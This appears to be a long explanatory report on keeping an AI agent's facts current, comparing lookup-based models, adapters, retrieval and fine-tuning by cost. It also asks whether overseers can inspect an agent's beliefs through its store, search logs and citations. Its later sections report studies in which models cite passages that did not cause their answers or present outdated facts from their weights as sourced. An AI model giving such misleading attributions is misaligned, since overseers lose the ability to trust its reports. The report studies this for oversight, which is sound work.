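The entries also have no dates, so replacing Lind with Reyes erases the answer to the auditor's question unless someone adds a separate relation for past chief executives.

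### Queries the model doesn't write out

Many facts don't fit the subject-relation-value pattern, and a badly worded query can miss one that does. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops both the pattern and the worded query. Its database holds short pieces of text copied from the training documents. When the model produces the lookup marker, software uses the model's internal vector at that position as the query. To make these vectors useful, the researchers generated a question for each marked fact. Training then pulled the vector at each marker towards the vector for its own question and away from the vectors for other questions.

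The model, with 360 million weights, answered 21.2% of SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions. An LMLM of the same size with written queries answered 5.6%, and an ordinary model 0.3%. A version trained on general web pages reached 21.7%. Feldman and colleagues point out that this is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the leaderboard, where models answer without looking anything up. The comparison is therefore between a small model with a database and a large one without.

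Switching off the database cut the 360-million-weight model's score on short factual statements from 47.4% to 27.4%, well below the ordinary model's 46.3%. This drop is better evidence than the earlier LMLM gave that facts stayed out of the weights. The results on biographies are harder to interpret, because the model scored 18.7% without its database and the ordinary model scored only 10.0%.

The model is still weak at deciding when to look something up, and forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. The design also makes errors harder to trace, because staff can read the retrieved text but not the query that fetched it. And because the database's keys are vectors from the model itself, further training could change the model's vectors so that they no longer match the stored keys. Feldman and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

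### Adding lookups to an existing model

Both of those designs require training a new model. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) instead uses LoRA to teach existing Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to look up facts. The training data is about 37,000 paragraphs that GPT-5 mini wrote from YAGO, a public database of facts. Each of 99 relations, such as "population", has its own token. When the model produces one of these tokens and names a subject, software inserts the value. The training loss again excludes the inserted values.

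KARLA doesn't remove the many facts these models learned in their original training. With an empty database, the 4-billion-weight version answered 24.7% of questions about obscure subjects, about the same as the untouched model's 23.4%. If a lookup fails, the model could therefore go back to answering "Lind".

A successful lookup, however, usually overrides the weights. To test this, Crespin and colleagues replaced the facts about 400 subjects with those of other subjects of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population and area. Without further training, KARLA gave the new answer to 96.1% of questions. The same base model scored 87.3% when it had the new facts in its prompt. For the best-known subjects, the scores were 95.6% and 77.8%. KARLA had been trained for this task and the prompted model hadn't, but the wider gap for well-known subjects fits the idea that strong memories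 compete with text in the context. KARLA avoids much of that competition by putting the value directly into the sentence the model is writing.

This could help with the request "send the contract notice", which doesn't mention a chief executive. A model trained this way starts a lookup when it is about to write a fact, so it might look up the recipient's name before writing it. This is uncertain because the model was trained on encyclopedic paragraphs and tested on questions and biographies, not emails.

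KARLA has two drawbacks for the supplier. Adding a relation such as "authorised signatory" requires more training, and when the database holds several values for a relation, the software picks one at random. If staff added Reyes without removing Lind, the notice would go to the right person about half the time.

### Documents as adapters

In parametric retrieval, a developer trains a small LoRA adapter on each passage in the store. An ordinary search still picks the passages for a question, but software adds their adapters to the model's weights instead of putting the text in its context. This keeps the context short, and some researchers hoped the model would reason better with knowledge in its weights.

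Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested what information such adapters hold. They wrote 600 questions about 300 news articles from 2025, after their models' training cutoffs, and supplied the right passages so that search errors couldn't affect the results. They trained each adapter on its passage, one rewritten version of the passage and three question-answer pairs.

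| Model | Neither | Adapters only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.5% | 64.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8% | 20.3% | 69.8% | 77.2% |

Adapters alone helped very little. Earlier papers had reported much better results, partly because their scoring penalised long answers. In one example, the model with the text correctly answered "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" and scored 0.33, while the model with the adapter answered "her nose" and scored 1.

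Tang and colleagues found that adapters from the same article resembled each other only slightly more than adapters from different articles. They conclude that an adapter preserves the general meaning of a passage and loses the details. For the contract notice, the agent needs a detail, the name "Reyes", and not just the information that Harrow has a new chief executive.

It is less clear why adapters help when the model also has the text. They may give the model information about the passage, or only make it better at answering this kind of question. To test this, the researchers trained one general question-answering adapter and compared it with the passages' own adapters on two older sets of questions that need several facts, providing the text in both cases. The general adapter did worse in five of six comparisons, which supports the first explanation. In the sixth, on Qwen2.5 1.5B, it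 did better, scoring 47.3% against 40.0%.

A folder of adapters can't replace the press release as a record, because nobody can read a name or a date in an adapter. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained for, or a close variant. The supplier would still have to keep the text to get good answers and to make new adapters whenever it changed models.

### One adapter for a whole history

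Training an adapter for every document is slow, so some systems use a second network to produce adapters directly. Tang and colleagues tested one that produced nearly the same adapter for every document. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) reports better results with a system called CLAM. CLAM reads an agent's past conversations in order, keeps a running summary as a fixed-size set of vectors, and turns that summary into a single adapter. A searchable copy of the conversations supplies the details.

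On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, Qwen3 4B scored 22.0% with the adapter alone, 40.6% with the searched text alone and 51.6% with both. The adapter helped most when the search had missed the evidence. On a second test, LongMemEval-S, using both scored only 1.7 points higher than using the text alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results are less encouraging for facts that had changed. On LongMemEval-S questions about such facts, Qwen3 4B scored 62% with text alone and 55% with both, and Gemma 2 2B scored 62% and 52%. There were only about 30 of these questions, so each drop amounts to two or three answers. Still, a supplier considering CLAM for customers' current details should first test it on facts that have changed.

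### Searching the weights

Parametric retrieval still needs a search engine to choose the adapters. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, moved the search into the model as well. They gave each layer a copy of one of its main components to hold new knowledge, and added a router that chooses between the copy and the original for each token. Training then had three stages:

1. Continued pretraining put about 170,000 news documents into the copies and left the rest of the model unchanged.
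2. Fine-tuning taught the model to write out a relevant passage from memory before answering.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for reproducing the right title and passage and for answering correctly.

The table shows accuracy on questions about the news. The best retrieval system fetched ten passages and used another model to choose three.

| Method | Qwen3 8B, English | Qwen3 8B, Chinese | Qwen3 14B, English | Qwen3 14B, Chinese |
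|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 6.8% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Training all the weights | 26.9% | 27.1% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RING | 35.1% | 32.4% | 41.2% | 37.9% |
| Best retrieval | 39.5% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 39.8% |

RING clearly beat ordinary training, but it beat the best retrieval system in only one of the four columns. That win is hard to interpret because the same retrieval system did slightly worse with the larger model. RING also kept more of what it had learned. As the researchers added up to 100,000 documents in batches, the fully trained model's accuracy fell from about 27% to 12%, while RING's stayed above 30%.

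The passage that RING writes before its answer looks like a retrieved document, but the model generated it. Xu and colleagues warn that the model may paraphrase or distort what it memorised, and that this makes answers harder to audit. The supplier's agent could produce a convincing press release that names the wrong person, and staff would have to find the original to notice the error. Xu and colleagues also say RING suits fairly stable collections, because refreshing it takes more training. Their news test added new facts but didn't measure whether the model drops old ones.

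### Moving facts from a store into the weights

A supplier might keep this week's changes in a store and train the model every few months on whatever has settled. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) built and tested a cycle of this kind in *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation*, using models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights.

One system estimates whether each new fact is already in the model's weights and stores it only if it appears to be missing. A smaller model decides the easy cases and passes doubtful ones to a larger model. The system removed up to 68% of redundant entries while keeping over 98% of the accuracy of a system that stored everything.

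From time to time, the system fine-tunes the model on stored facts, both as sentences and as question-answer pairs. It then asks the model m questions about each fact without retrieval and deletes the stored copy if

(1/m) Σ EM(answerⱼ, aⱼ) ≥ τ

EM is 1 when the model's answer exactly matches the right answer aⱼ, and 0 otherwise. With five questions and a threshold τ of 0.8, the system would delete Harrow's entry once the model got four right.

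Li, Nie and colleagues report that the model did learn facts this way, and that the system then stopped storing them when they came up again. But as they describe the method, the system decides whether to delete a fact by testing the model on the same questions used in training. A model could pass by memorising those answers and still fail to work out who signs for Harrow. It could also pass in April and then lose the fact in the next round of training, after the system had deleted the text.

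Another problem is that the system moves facts that the model lacks, regardless of how long they are likely to stay true. Harrow's founding year would be a good candidate, but its chief executive would not, because the weights would again contain an old name when Reyes leaves. The benchmark can't measure how serious this problem is, because its facts come from ZsRE, a fixed set, and don't change after the model has learned them.

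Keeping the stored copy would preserve the date and source for the auditor and let the supplier repeat the training later. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) compared training a model on facts from conversations with repeatedly summarising the conversations. After three rounds, the summaries retained 36.8% of the facts, and the trained model retained more than twice as many. But each round of training used all the conversations, including the original, so the trained model's result depended on keeping the text.

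Some risks remain even with a stored copy. In Anand's experiments, a thousand edits made a model worse at judging retrieved documents, even about unedited facts. Repeated fine-tuning on stored facts might do similar harm, making the agent worse at using the store that was meant to correct it.

A system can also separate recent from settled facts without training the model. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) describes an external memory in which every link between two ideas has a fast strength and a slow one. The fast strength rises when the ideas appear together and soon fades. The slow one builds up with repetition and keeps the fast one from fading completely. The memory remains when the model is replaced, since none of it is in the weights. But repetition is a poor guide to who holds a job now. One press release about Reyes might not outweigh nine years of documents linking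 Lind to Harrow.

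## What does each method cost?

Keeping "Reyes" in a store saves the supplier a training run, but the model has to read extra text whenever the agent looks the name up. Training costs much more at the start but adds no cost per question. Which method is cheaper depends largely on how many questions the agent handles before the facts change again.

### One formula for four methods

From one update to the next, a method costs

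C = F + E + cQ

F is the fixed cost of making the update, E the cost of checking the result, c the extra cost of each query, and Q the number of queries before the next update. The sums below are estimates based on published prices and stated assumptions, not actual bills.

For training, F is mostly computing time. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the weights should change. Continued pretraining of a model with 8 billion weights on 6 billion tokens, the amount in Öncel and colleagues' smaller runs, therefore takes

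6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁹) = 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations

If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ of these operations a second, the run takes 200 chip-hours. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chip rents, gives an average of $2.80 per chip-hour for March 2026, so the run would cost $560. At the $5.19 that AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists for Atlanta, it would cost $1,038.

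The same rule covers the other ways of changing weights. Retraining the model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, a small amount by current standards, would cost about $187,000. For knowledge editing, if finding the new value for one fact means running 10,000 tokens through the model, that step takes just over a second of computing and costs about a tenth of a cent.

With retrieval, c is mainly the price of the extra text. If each search adds 2,000 tokens and the model costs $0.10 per million, as GPT-6 Luna does on OpenAI's price list, c is $0.0002. Luna's weights are closed, so its price only stands in for the cost of running an open model. It is a plausible stand-in. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, a study from the carmaker BMW, estimate $0.10 per million input tokens for a 3-billion-weight model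 on busy rented machines and $0.38 for one with 70 billion. With only six users at a time, their estimates rise to $0.52 and $6.45, because the rent is the same when the machine is idle. (They describe the chips as H100s, but the AWS machine they priced has older A100s, so the figures are rough.)

| Method | Fixed cost per update | Extra cost per query | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $187,000 | None | Everything the agent does |
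| Continued pretraining | $560 | None | Everything the agent does |
| Knowledge editing | Under a cent per fact | None | The edited facts, what follows from them, and general ability |
| Retrieval | Under a cent per document, plus staff time | $0.0002 | Whether the agent finds the right document and uses it |

Editing looks almost free here, but the computing bill was never the argument against it.

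### When does training become cheaper?

If we ignore the costs of checking and of keeping the store, continued pretraining and retrieval cost the same when cQ = F, which happens at 560 / 0.0002 = 2.8 million queries. To reach that number, a supplier with ten thousand customers would need an average of 280 queries about each customer before the next update.

| Change to the example | Training cost | Retrieval cost per query | Break-even |
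|---|---|---|---|
| None | $560 | $0.0002 | 2.8 million queries |
| AWS's rent | $1,038 | $0.0002 | 5.2 million |
| Every retrieved token cached | $560 | $0.00002 | 28 million |
| Model 100 times larger, tokens 20 times dearer | $56,000 | $0.004 | 14 million |
| One paid web search per query | $560 | $0.0102 | 55,000 |

If the supplier repeated the run every week, it would spend about $29,000 a year on training and need 2.8 million queries a week, or 400,000 a day, to break even. If each run used only 1/52 of the text, the 52 runs together would cost the same as one large run, though each would still need testing.

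The size of the model matters less than one might expect. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, so if T is the number of training tokens and t the number that each search adds, the break-even in pure computing is

Q = 6NT / 2Nt = 3T / t

N, the number of weights, cancels out, so with 6 billion training tokens and 2,000 retrieved tokens, Q is 9 million for a model of any size. The table's figure of 2.8 million is lower because Luna's price is about three times the bare computing cost of an 8-billion-weight model. Real prices aren't strictly proportional to model size. OpenAI charges $2.00 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, 20 times Luna's price, and doesn't publish either model's size. The table uses that price ratio for the larger model.

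Caching makes retrieval cheaper, because a provider can save its processing of a stretch of text and charge less when the next request starts with the same text. Luna's cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, and GPT-6.2 Sol's cost a twentieth. But searches for Harrow and for another customer return different passages, so the 28 million in the table is an upper limit. Caching helps more within one long task, where the model rereads the same press release at every step.

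The web search row shows that a search fee can far exceed the price of reading the text. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search costs 50 times as much as reading 2,000 tokens with Luna. Searching uploaded files costs a quarter as much per search, plus $0.10 a day for each gigabyte stored beyond the first. Sturm and colleagues, who ran their own search, treated its cost as negligible.

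To produce the deeper kind of belief, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 generated documents per fact. Writing those 20 million tokens would cost $10 at Luna's output price, and training an 8-billion-weight model on them, mixed with as much ordinary text, would add nearly $4. Training would then cost the supplier less than retrieval only if the fact came up about 69,000 times before it changed. Questions about who leads a large country might come up that often, but questions about who runs Harrow Foods won't.

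### The price of a wrong answer

At the break-even point the two methods cost the same, but retrieval gave more right answers in most of the direct comparisons.

Sturm and colleagues put a price on the difference. They calculate the expected cost of getting one question solved as

(G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

G is the cost of producing an answer, V the cost of a person checking it, and S the chance that it is right. After a wrong answer, the user tries again with probability R and otherwise does the work by hand at cost H. If the user never tries again, the formula reduces to G + V + H(1 − S). With V set at $0.10 and H at $1, and ignoring G, a system that is right 60% of the time costs $0.50 per question and one that is right 90% of the time costs $0.20. The $0.30 difference is 1,500 times the cost of the retrieved text.

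They applied this to questions about car manuals and reports of vehicle faults, assuming the system needs refreshing every seven days. Retrieval was the most expensive to run but had the lowest cost per solved question. On the fault reports, an unadapted model cost $1.43 per question, more than having a person do all the work. The dollar values for human work are assumptions, and GPT-4o wrote the questions and marked the answers. The ranking is still believable because, at almost any realistic wage, errors cost more than tokens.

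### Testing and running new weights

Every new set of weights needs testing, and testing agents is expensive because one task can take dozens of model calls. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, cost several hundred dollars. A pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, another such set, cost more than $1,000 for two of three frontier models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that one run of OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, can cost thousands of dollars per model.

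Safety tests add to the cost. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), testing one agent took about 1,000 tasks and 150 million tokens, at an estimated $50 to $500 depending on the model. Some of these estimates look low. At the prices the paper lists, a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 would cost $1,050, not $500.

A small model is cheaper to test. The same 150 million tokens would cost $35 at Luna's prices, compared with $560 for training. Somebody also has to read the results, which adds $100 for 1,000 answers at Sturm and colleagues' $0.10 per check. A $1,000 test of a frontier model, repeated weekly, would cost $52,000 a year.

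The supplier also has to keep a customised model online, whereas customers of a standard model share its machines. By Sturm and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o and the car manuals, at Microsoft's prices from June 2025, fine-tuning on 13,936 question-answer pairs would cost about $13, but a week of hosting at $1.70 an hour would cost $286. Retrieval added about a third of a cent per request, partly because its answers were longer, so fine-tuning would break even at roughly 88,000 requests a week.

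### Building and maintaining the store

Indexing Harrow's press release costs almost nothing. *The Commercial Tax* (Sanchez and Dehnad, 2026) reports that embedding services charge between $0.02 and $0.15 per million tokens, so embedding a 1,000-token document costs at most a fiftieth of a cent. Finding every older document that names Lind and marking it as out of date might take an employee ten minutes, and the wages for that time would cost more than indexing thousands of press releases.

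Bills are larger when the supplier changes its embedding model, because the old vectors no longer match the new ones. Sanchez and Dehnad calculate that re-embedding 10 gigabytes of text through a commercial service costs $46 to $346, or about $23 for a buyer who can wait. An open embedding model has no charge per token, but someone has to provide the machine to run it.

Some systems have a language model read the whole store and build a graph of the people, companies and events in it. Sanchez and Dehnad estimate that this would cost between $296,000 and $4.6 million for a terabyte. They scaled up from a collection of under 6 megabytes, so their figures are only a rough warning that the cost could be high.

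The extra expense may not improve the answers. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared search methods on an invented company's files, adding documents until there were 512,000. They estimated that three graph systems would need between 2.9 billion and 102 billion tokens of model work to index the full set. Ordinary keyword search needed none and scored higher than the graph systems at every size those systems managed to index. The questions suited keyword search because they often repeated exact terms from the documents, but it also beat the graph systems tested on reworded questions.

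### Many searches in one task

An agent often searches more than once. Wang and colleagues compared a single keyword search with two agents that used the same model, on 150 of the questions and with all 512,000 documents in the store. The score combines correctness and completeness.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword search | 1 | 5,800 | 54.8 |
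| Agent with keyword search | 5.8 | 101,000 | 69.4 |
| Agent that browses folders and files | 36.1 | 895,000 | 36.9 |

The agent with keyword search used 17 times as many tokens as the single search and gained 14.6 points. If each point means one more solved question in a hundred, and a person would charge $1 to solve one, the gain is worth about $0.15 per question. The extra tokens cost $0.01 per question at Luna's input price, well below the value of the gain. At GPT-6.2 Sol's price they cost $0.19, which is more than the gain is worth unless caching covers much of the text. Browsing files cost the most and did worst, because the agent often failed to find the right document in a large store.

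Repeated searches also take time. Retrieval at most doubled the answering time in WikiBigEdit, but search times vary widely elsewhere. In *ShiftRAG* (2026), looking up the vectors took 0.02 seconds and writing the answer took 2.64. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), with 50,000 documents, the slowest 5% of queries took at least 7 seconds in one setup and 18 in another. A third setup stayed below 0.3 seconds, but its search results were much worse. The slower setups added steps to the vector lookup, such as reordering the results or compressing the text.

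*TeleRAG* (2025) reports that searching on a graphics chip instead of an ordinary processor made the search four to six times faster and the whole answer 1.5 to 1.8 times faster. But the index took up 61 gigabytes, more than many such chips can hold. The number of searches can matter more than the speed of each. *Towards Understanding Systems Trade-offs in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Model Inference* (2024) found that how often a system searched again while writing an answer changed the total time by a factor of nearly 100. An 18-second delay is acceptable for a contract notice but probably too long for a customer on the telephone.

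### Who can change the weights?

The supplier can choose the cheapest method only if it has access to the model's weights. With an open model, it can edit the weights or continue the pretraining, but it usually can't repeat the original training even if it has the money, because few developers release the training text. The developer of a closed model can use all four methods, but its customers generally can't edit the weights and can train the model only in the ways the developer offers.

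OpenAI is withdrawing that offer in three stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will become unable to start new jobs, though their existing models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. The fine-tuning price list now includes only GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. Training GPT-4.1 on the 6 billion tokens in the example would cost $150,000, at $25 per million tokens. Other developers may have different rules, but a new OpenAI customer has to use retrieval or put the facts in the prompt.

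Such a customer can't entirely avoid the cost of new weights. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and a supplier whose agent runs on that model would then have to pay to test a replacement.

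## Can people read an agent's beliefs from its external store?

A customer that can't train its agent's model has to keep current facts in a store, which may also make the agent's beliefs easier to inspect. Staff can open the address book and read "Reyes", which they couldn't do with the name "Lind" in a file of weights. If an agent kept its beliefs in files, people could check them before the agent acted on them.

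That hope depends on four premises:

1. People can read the store and understand what it holds.
2. The agent consults the store before it answers or acts.
3. What the agent retrieves determines what it says and does.
4. The weights hold no competing belief that would make a difference.

All four have to hold for the same action. If the last three each held independently for 90% of an agent's actions, all three would hold for only 73%.

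### The case for knowledge outside the weights

In *Large Knowledge Models* (2025), the researcher Eric Drexler describes a far more ambitious store than a folder of documents. AI systems would gather public information, filter out noise, compare independent sources and add their own conclusions. Each conclusion would stay linked to its reasoning and sources so people could trace it. For example, the entry "Reyes can sign for Harrow" would link to the press release and to Harrow's rules on who may sign. Drexler points out that nobody can attach a source to a fact inside a model's weights, as they can to a separate entry. People can also add, update or remove entries without retraining the model.

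*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, a position paper by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from a weakness in ordinary retrieval, which is that people can check a cited document but not how the model weighed it against another or drew a conclusion from it. Models learn such judgement and skill from training text that rarely states the rules. The supplier's staff, for example, can check that Harrow's press release names Reyes, but they have no document that shows how the agent judges when an email counts as formal notice.

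Liu and colleagues propose recording this kind of knowledge in "Knowledge Objects". Each would hold a claim, the evidence for it, its limits and a record of who has checked it. Their example is a warning that a common way of sharing one database connection causes errors above 100 requests a second. The object lists 12 incident reports as evidence and names the engineer who approved it. When a second engineer finds an exception, he adds it to the object, and later users see both the warning and the exception.

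This would give people much more to inspect, but the paper reports no experiment. A written rule also doesn't prove that the model followed it or will follow it next time. Liu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasoning can be plausible and still wrong. A Knowledge Object lets an expert check whether a claim is true, but not whether the agent acts on it, and the other three premises still have to hold.

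### What can a person do with a million passages?

The two proposals differ on what the store should contain. Drexler would keep knowledge as vectors, because they can express more than text and avoid the loss of meaning when ideas are put into words. Liu and colleagues want readable claims, "not embeddings or compressed representations". Their argument is better for oversight. A person can't read a vector, so a model would have to translate it, and the person would have to trust the translation. Drexler's source links would help by letting the person read the sources, but they wouldn't show whether the vector means the same thing.

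Plain text has a problem of its own, which is volume. A million passages of 200 words each would take one person more than seven years of full-time work to read, at 250 words a minute. An overseer could read a random sample instead. If a share p of the passages is wrong, a sample of n passages contains at least one wrong passage with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the passages are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one. If only 100 of the million passages are wrong, a sample of 1,000 has a 10% chance of including one. Sampling is therefore a good way to judge a store's general quality, but it is unlikely to find the one February note that names Lind.

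A search for "Harrow chief executive" would find that note in seconds, but somebody has to think to search for it. Software could group passages about the same fact and flag contradictions within each group. Staff would then see the Harrow conflict without searching for it, provided the software recognised that the passages concerned the same post.

Liu and colleagues answer the worry about volume by pointing to Wikipedia, where only about 0.1% of articles have passed the strictest review. The supplier could likewise have staff approve bank details and contract terms and label everything else as unchecked. Each approval would serve every later user. This is sensible, though it assumes that people can tell beforehand which entries will matter.

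Someone who reads the entire store may still not know what the agent believes. Staff can read both the January newsletter and the March press release, but which name the agent will use depends on its query, the ranking of the results and the model, none of which is in the files.

### Whether the agent looked

An overseer can check the second premise fairly easily, because software can log every search. Models differ greatly in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts from real users' conversations to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash for 584, Grok 4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

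Instructions about searching explain part of the difference, but the model itself mattered more when Amani and colleagues swapped published copies of OpenAI's standing instructions between its models. An older model, o4-mini, searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 prompts under its own instructions and only 169 under those of o4-mini.

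A supplier that replaces its agent's model could therefore change how often the agent consults the store, even if every file and instruction stays the same. Staff would see the change in the search log but not by reading the files.

### A citation that supports and a citation that caused

Many systems attach citations to their answers, but a citation may not show where a belief came from. The cited passage may not support the answer, which anyone can check by reading it. Or the passage may support the answer without having caused it, so the model would have written the same thing without it.

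Suppose that in February the agent writes "Lind" from its weights and then cites the newsletter, which also gives that name. The citation is correct. But if staff delete the newsletter in March, expecting the agent to stop naming Lind, the agent will continue to do so because the name came from its weights.

Recent audits found many failures of the simpler kind. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and studied the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. They used a classifier to compare 12,175 statements with the pages cited for them, and estimate that the pages supported 56.7%. This figure corrects for the classifier being stricter than people. When the researchers checked 100 statements by hand, they disagreed with the classifier on 19, and in 16 of those they thought the page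 did support the statement. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. In a clear failure, the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

An overview's accuracy, measured against criteria written by physicians, was surprisingly unrelated to how well its statements matched their sources. The audit covered one product and one subject, and many of the questions were longer than a normal search.

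Other audits also found weak sourcing, though they measured it differently. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations in three models' answers to biomedical research questions, excluding citations to nonexistent papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly in 46.7%. In a 2025 audit of news answers, public broadcasters in 18 countries found serious sourcing problems in 31% of more than 3,000 replies from four assistants, according to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*.

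The cause of a citation is harder to test, because a reader can't see it on the page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested it by moving a few words and checking whether the citation followed. They concluded that up to 57% of citations did not reflect real use of the source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B with better controls.

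The researchers gave the model a question and five passages, and told it to end each sentence with one citation. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

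Some citations might move whenever the passages change at all, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate without the copied words:

effect = P(cites the altered passage | words added) − P(cites it | words not added)

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero because removing the words restores the original passages and the original answer. The control mattered more when the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model then cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time, but it did so every time without the added words, so the high rate isn't evidence that the added words caused the citations.

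The table shows how often the citation moved in the main version. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other researchers made by training Qwen2.5 7B with rewards for correct answers.

| Question set | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
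| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate on Wikipedia questions at about one citation in seven, but their counts for the untrained model, 145 out of 1,123, are closer to one in eight. Rewarding right answers did not improve the citations of any of the three agents, and R-Search did slightly worse than the model it came from. That makes sense, since a right answer earns the same reward whichever passage the agent cites. But the researchers switched off the agents' own searching to keep the passages identical, so the agents might behave differently in normal use.

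It is less certain what the moved citations mean, because once the words "Heath Ledger plays the" are in the cartoon passage, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but haven't checked how often it applies. The citations that didn't move don't prove much either, because Qwen2.5 7B may well have produced the Joker actor's name from its training and then cited the right article for it. The experiment shows that matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't measure how many answers came from the passages they cite.

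*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that nobody can settle this from inputs and outputs alone, and traces the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that produce citations. The supplier can run a cruder test by removing the cited document and repeating the task. If the agent still writes "Lind", it didn't need that document. It may have found the name in another one, though, so staff would have to remove every document that names Lind before they could conclude that the name came from the weights.

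### What the log leaves out

A full log of searches, results and actions is a better record than a list of citations. Amani and colleagues found that some claims in the assistants' answers came from search results the answers didn't cite. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved.

But a log shows only what the agent read, not what it assumed. A perfect log for the Harrow notice might show the agent opening the contract, finding the press release and writing to Reyes. It wouldn't show that the agent assumed an email counts as written notice, an idea it picked up in training. If a clause the agent didn't open requires registered post, the notice may be invalid even though every entry in the log is correct.

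Unsourced claims are common. In the health audit, 20.8% of the statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. Amani and colleagues found that claims without support in the search results, which probably came from the weights, were often inaccurate. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested chatbots for ten weeks on 22 questions about British public life and found that they sometimes presented outdated information as current.

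An agent restricted to a trusted store may still answer from its weights. ChatEurope (2026), a news project run by European media organisations, has a chatbot that answers only from a curated collection of articles. Its team reports that making the model rely on these articles instead of its general knowledge was harder than connecting it to them. The team credits the design of the search with solving this problem, but gives no error rate. Limited memory models, which train with their facts in a database, are a more thorough attempt to keep facts out of the weights, but they could still complete many factual statements with the database switched off.

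The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. A log can still narrow down where a mistake came from. If the agent wrote to Lind without searching, and Lind's name appears nowhere in its context, the name must have come from its weights.

### Reading the weights instead

Weights are more readable than the argument for external stores usually assumes. The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three models write encyclopedias from memory alone. Each began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Software collected the links in that article, removed duplicates and generic terms, asked the model for an article on each remaining subject, and then repeated the process with each new article. GPT-5 mini wrote about a million articles, and a DeepSeek model and Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each.

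With this method, the overseer doesn't need to know what to search for, because the subjects come from the model's own links. To check the results, another model split a sample of articles into single claims and compared them with Wikipedia or selected websites. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of GPT-5 mini's claims, contradicted 1.2%, and was insufficient to judge the other 30.5%.

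A claim with insufficient evidence may still be true. Saeed and Razniewski give an example in *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper from September. In an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and had no evidence on the other six. The wider set of websites supported five of those six. Claims about subjects further from the starting point were also harder to check. The supported share fell from 94% for subjects one link away to 56% for those six links away, while the contradicted share never rose above 2%.

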